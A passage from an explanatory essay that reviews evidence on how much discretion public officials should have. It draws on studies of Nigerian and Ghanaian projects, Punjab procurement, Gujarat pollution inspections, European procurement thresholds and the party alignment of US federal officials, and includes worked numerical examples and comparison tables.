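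The survey measures the same people's opinions of both autonomy and quality. Officials who like their jobs may rate both highly, which would produce a link between the two ratings even if autonomy had no effect on the agency's work. *Does quantity mean quality?*, another article on Brazil that also uses a survey of more than 3,200 respondents, compares the country's autonomous regulatory agencies with other agencies. It does not support the claim that the autonomous ones have greater capacity and perform better.

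Comparing agencies can also mislead if governments already give each agency about the right amount of freedom. In the table above, such a government would set autonomy at 0.3 for the weak agency and 0.8 for the capable one, resulting in quality of 0.045 and 0.32. A researcher would see quality rising with autonomy, even though more autonomy would make either agency perform worse. Bersch and Fukuyama allow for differences in capacity, which reduces this problem to the extent that their measure of capacity is accurate.

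Researchers usually look for a peak in survey data by fitting a curve with a squared term, but that curve can peak even when the true relationship only flattens out. Suppose quality is the square root of autonomy, so that autonomy of 0, 0.25 and 1 gives quality of 0, 0.5 and 1. The quadratic curve through those three points peaks at an autonomy of 0.875 and then declines, although true quality never falls. Jo Thori Lind and Halvor Mehlum (2010) proposed a stricter test, which requires the slope to be clearly positive at the low end of the data and clearly negative at the high end. Bersch and Fukuyama describe their result on discretion as initial evidence.

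### Unfinished projects in Nigeria and Ghana

Records of completed work avoid the problem of officials rating their own agencies. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) combines a survey of management in 63 Nigerian civil service organisations with independent engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects, such as dams, boreholes and schools. The engineers measured how much of each project the responsible organisation had completed, and found that more than a third of the projects had never started.

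"Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery: Evidence from the Nigerian Civil Service" scores each organisation on two kinds of management practice. The autonomy score covers whether staff at all levels contribute to planning and can adapt their work to the project in hand. The other score covers incentives and monitoring, such as rewards for good performance and the collection of performance data. Project completion rates were about 18 percent higher in organisations one standard deviation higher on autonomy, and about 14 percent lower in those one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring.

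This result is surprising for a country that Fukuyama thought had too much autonomy. The two may be describing different things, since Fukuyama had in mind officials who break rules for private gain, while Rasul and Rogger's survey measures whether managers let staff use their knowledge. Monitoring in a weak civil service may also produce little besides paperwork. Causation may also run the other way, because managers may trust staff who already finish their projects and watch the ones who don't. The study compares organisations that had chosen their own practices, so it cannot rule this out.

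*Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2018) matched progress reports on 3,600 projects in Ghana with a similar survey of ministries and departments. Again, autonomy went with more completed projects, and incentives and monitoring with fewer. The Ghanaian study has the same weakness as the Nigerian one, so their agreement makes chance a less likely explanation but does not establish the direction of the effect.

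### Buying paper in Punjab

An experiment can show whether autonomy affects performance, because the researchers decide who gets more freedom. *The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. These officers buy everyday goods for public offices, such as printer paper and toner. A government auditor normally has to approve each purchase before they can pay the supplier.

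The researchers randomly assigned the officers to four groups. One group got more autonomy through a larger cash balance to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents that auditors could demand. A second could earn bonuses for good value, a third got both the autonomy and the bonuses, and the fourth carried on as before. Because the goods are standard, the researchers could record each item's features and compare prices for the same quality.

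Autonomy alone cut prices by 9 percent without reducing quality, while bonuses alone had little effect on average. The results depended heavily on the auditor. Autonomy saved the most money in districts where the auditor held back approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses worked only where the auditor approved purchases promptly, presumably because officers elsewhere could do little to get a better price.

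The effect of giving officers autonomy can depend on who was supervising them, as an invented example shows. Suppose an item costs 100 under a prompt auditor and 115 under a slow one, because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money. With autonomy it costs 103 everywhere, because officers are a little less careful when nobody checks beforehand. Autonomy then cuts the average price from 109 to 103 if six auditors in ten are slow, but raises it from 101.5 to 103 if only one in ten is.

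Officers in this experiment still had to answer for their purchases afterwards. In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary for general readers, the researchers recommend combining greater autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase. They warn that in the long run, greater autonomy might attract dishonest people to the job. A short experiment with existing staff cannot detect this effect. They add that giving auditors less power might also change who applies to be an auditor, perhaps for the better.

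### Choosing which factories to inspect

Gujarat, in western India, has strict limits on industrial pollution but too few inspectors to enforce them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run with the state's environmental regulator on 960 heavily polluting plants. In the year before the study, the average plant was inspected about 1.2 times, and about 40% of plants were inspected less often than the rules required.

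The researchers gave half the plants extra inspections and chose the timing of these visits at random, so the regulator could not decide where to send them. According to J-PAL's project summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each treated plant got one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of almost three a year.

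Doubling the number of inspections had very little effect. In one set of estimates in the paper's supplement, about 60 percent of pollution readings met the legal standard at plants with no extra inspections. The extra inspections raised this by 2.5 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The researchers attribute the weak effect to random visits finding fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own visits did.

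"The Value of Regulatory Discretion" separates the effect of the number of inspections from the effect of letting the regulator choose which plants to inspect. It uses data from a field experiment in India to estimate a model of a regulator that has a rough idea of how much each plant pollutes. The regulator concentrated the inspections it chose on a few plants. Half of the plants got fewer than one such inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most might get ten. The model implies that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

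The value of letting officials choose which plants to inspect depends on how much they know. Suppose two plants in ten are very dirty, and an inspection cuts pollution by 10 units at a dirty plant and by 1 at any other. A random inspection then cuts pollution by 2.8 units on average. An official who picks a dirty plant eight times in ten cuts it by 8.2 on average, and one who does so half the time cuts it by 5.5. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information was poor and that better monitoring of plants would reduce emissions further.

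Officials in Gujarat also had discretion over punishment, which the experiment left unchanged. The staff who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from the extra inspections. Even after a reading more than five times the legal limit, they took no further action about 70 percent of the time. The experiment was not designed to show whether this was a sensible use of limited resources or leniency that the public would not want.

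The threefold figure compares complete freedom to choose with none. A mixture might be better than either, because an occasional random visit can reveal a dirty plant that the regulator didn't suspect, but the published comparison does not cover mixtures.

### Letting officials choose the bidders

Procurement law often requires officials to hold an open auction for contracts above a certain value but lets them choose which firms to invite for smaller ones. Contracts just under the threshold should otherwise resemble those just over it, so researchers can compare the two groups to see what this freedom does, but their studies disagree.

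Decio Coviello, Andrea Guglielmo and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2018) compared public works in Italy where officials had more or less discretion over whom to invite to bid. When officials could choose, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly. The works were no worse on the study's measures, and perhaps better, even though repeated wins can be a sign of favouritism. The prospect of repeat business may have given firms a reason to do good work. The result held after the researchers allowed for regional differences in corruption and court efficiency.

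Ferenc Szucs, in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found the opposite in Hungary. Officials with more discretion paid higher prices and chose less productive firms. They also tended to set the expected value of a contract just low enough to avoid an open auction. Filip Palguta and Jan Pertold (2017) found the same practice in the Czech Republic after a reform introduced similar thresholds. Contracts just below the thresholds were more likely to go to firms with anonymous owners. Such manipulation is itself evidence of a problem, and it makes comparisons between contracts just above and below a threshold less reliable because the two groups are no longer alike.

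Results differ even within Italy. Audinga Baltrunaite and colleagues (2021) studied a reform that gave municipalities discretion over more of their public works. More contracts went to politically connected firms, and the winning firms were less productive. These effects came mainly from weaker procurement offices, which is consistent with Fukuyama's argument about capacity. Competence matters in richer administrations too. Francesco Decarolis and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, estimated that if every American federal office were as competent as NASA, contract delays across their sample would fall by 4.8 million days and cost overruns by $6.7 billion.

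Corruption is harder to study because it is secret. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis et al. 2020) uses a confidential list of Italian firms and officials investigated for corruption. A large expansion of discretionary procedures in the 2000s barely increased the share of contracts that went to investigated firms. But discretion was associated with corruption when officials invited fewer bidders than the law required or judged bids on criteria other than price. Investigated officials chose these risky procedures more often, yet administrations with an official under investigation used them less. The researchers interpret this as a sign that someone higher up was restricting discretion where corruption was likely.

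The disagreements are easier to understand given how easily officials could favour a firm and who would notice. In Punjab, the goods were standard, so anyone could compare prices afterwards. Building works vary, so an official can defend an expensive choice by pointing to quality. In Italy, discretion did little harm where several firms competed on price and where superiors appeared to be watching for abuse. Politically connected firms gained where offices were weak.

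### Where to put the threshold

A value threshold is a compromise between applying rules to every contract and allowing discretion over every contract. Suppose contracts are equally likely to have any value up to €500,000, and an open auction takes €5,000 of staff time whatever the contract's size. Discretion saves that time but loses a fixed percentage of the contract's value to favouritism. Officials should then have discretion over every contract on which the expected loss is below €5,000.

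| Share lost to favouritism | Best threshold | Average cost at the best threshold | Average cost if every contract has an auction | Average cost if officials always have discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €500,000 | €2,500 | €5,000 | €2,500 |
| 2% | €250,000 | €3,750 | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| 4% | €125,000 | €4,375 | €5,000 | €10,000 |
| 10% | €50,000 | €4,750 | €5,000 | €25,000 |

The best threshold for requiring an auction falls as officials become less trustworthy, and the gain from having a threshold shrinks. If officials are honest enough, full discretion is best. An intermediate threshold is best here only because the burden of an auction is fixed, while the loss from favouritism grows with the size of the contract.

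Comparing contracts just above and just below the value at which strict rules begin to apply can show a government whether to move that threshold a little. If discretion does better there, the threshold is too low. The comparison doesn't show how far to move it, because the results may differ for much larger or smaller contracts. Rodrigo Carril (2021) used a model of American federal purchases to estimate the best threshold. Carril found that the rules prevented little waste compared with the burden of complying with them, and that the best threshold was well above the one in force. This estimate favors an intermediate level of discretion, but it depends on the model being right about contracts far from the actual threshold.

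### Misaligned officials and turnover

The dispute over dismissals in the previous section depends on whether officials who disagree with the president do worse work. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, 2023) matched the personnel records of American federal employees from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data. Political appointees changed with the party in the White House, by design. Career officials did not join or leave with changes of president, so at any time many of them belonged to the other party.

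Spenkuch and colleagues compared the contracts that the same procurement officers handled under presidents of their own party and of the other party, so differences between officers don't affect the result. When officers were misaligned with the president, cost overruns were higher by 8 percent of the average overrun. For example, if the average overrun were 10 percent of a contract's value, a misaligned officer's would be 10.8 percent. The researchers think misaligned officers were less motivated, and their evidence fits this better than deliberate obstruction.

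This gives some support to the ally principle, and to people who want presidents to have officials who share their aims. It does not estimate what would happen if presidents could replace misaligned officials. With the figures above, replacing a misaligned officer with an ally would reduce overruns by 0.8 percentage points a year, or 3.2 over a four-year term. But if the ally's inexperience added 4 points to overruns in the first year, the government would be worse off, and the next president might want to replace the officer again.

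Studies of turnover suggest that such losses can occur. Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022) compared Brazilian municipalities where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with ones where it narrowly won. New parties replaced more staff in the schools they controlled than re-elected parties did, and pupils' test scores there were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Scores did not fall in local schools that the municipality didn't run, so general disruption from the change of government is an unlikely cause.

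David Lewis (2007) compared the grades that George W. Bush's administration gave to US federal programmes. Programmes under politically appointed bureau chiefs got lower management grades than those under career officials, partly because career chiefs had more experience of managing bureaus and stayed longer. Presidents may also give appointees the more difficult or controversial programmes, which could explain some of the gap, although Lewis tried to allow for this.

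Historical evidence from the Pendleton Act of 1883 is mixed. Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu found that post offices made fewer delivery errors and had lower unit costs once the reform covered them. Diana Moreira and Santiago Pérez found that in the larger customs districts, the only ones the Act covered, competitive examinations brought in better-qualified employees and reduced turnover but did not make revenue collection cheaper. One reason may be that managers hired more people into posts exempt from the examinations. Protection from political hiring seems to improve some kinds of work, but politicians can get around it.

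All these American results predate Schedule Policy/Career. In the years Spenkuch and colleagues studied, career officials could expect to keep their jobs whichever party won, so the data cannot show how officials behave when they know a new president may dismiss them at will.

### Which studies could find a peak

Most of the studies here compare two levels of autonomy. To find out whether performance is best at an intermediate level, a study needs at least three, far enough apart to include any peak.

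| Study | What officials were freer to do | Levels compared | Could it show a peak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bersch and Fukuyama | Work without political or legal constraints | Many, as officials perceived them | Yes, but only in perceived quality |
| Rasul and Rogger | Help plan and adapt their work | Many, across organisations | Not from the average effect alone |
| Bandiera and colleagues | Buy goods without prior approval | Two | No |
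| Duflo and colleagues | Choose which plants to inspect | Two, partly simulated | No |
| Coviello and colleagues; Szucs | Choose which firms may bid | Two, near a threshold | No |
| Carril | Avoid strict procurement rules | Many, simulated | Yes, if the model is right |
| Spenkuch and colleagues | Nothing; only the president changed | None | No |

George Krause, David Lewis and James Douglas (2006) compared how accurately American states forecast their tax revenue. In some states, politicians choose both the head and the staff of the forecasting agency. Other states select both on merit, and some use politics at one level and merit at the other. Forecasts were most accurate under the mixed arrangements. A politically chosen head may keep experts attentive to what the government needs, while experts can resist a convenient but unrealistic number. Revenue forecasts suit such a study unusually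 well because the true figure arrives within a year or so and nobody can dispute it. However, the states chose their own systems, and those with mixed systems may have differed in other ways that affected their forecasts.

Even a study with many levels of autonomy would be a weak test of the models if it measured the wrong kind of freedom. In most of the models, an agency's power matters because it changes policy. An officer in Punjab decides where to buy printer paper, and an inspector in Gujarat decides which factory to visit on a given day, but neither decides how much the government should spend or how much pollution the law should permit. Such studies bear on the claims, made by Aghion and Tirole and by Gailmard and Patty, that freedom makes officials work harder and lets them use what they know. Rasul and Rogger's autonomy score comes a little closer to measuring power over policy because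 it includes a say in planning.

None of these studies tests the argument about swings between presidents. Anderson and Potoski's spending data remain the closest evidence for it. The claim about pandering is even harder to test, because a researcher would need to know what politicians would have proposed when facing a weaker or stronger bureaucracy, and researchers often can't see politicians' proposals any better than voters can.

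Experiments with more than two levels of autonomy are easier to arrange for routine tasks than for policy decisions. The Punjab government could have tested several cash limits on different groups of officers to see whether savings kept growing or began to reverse as the limit rose. Governments are unlikely to assign power over policy at random, so evidence on that will probably continue to come from reforms that politicians chose for their own reasons.
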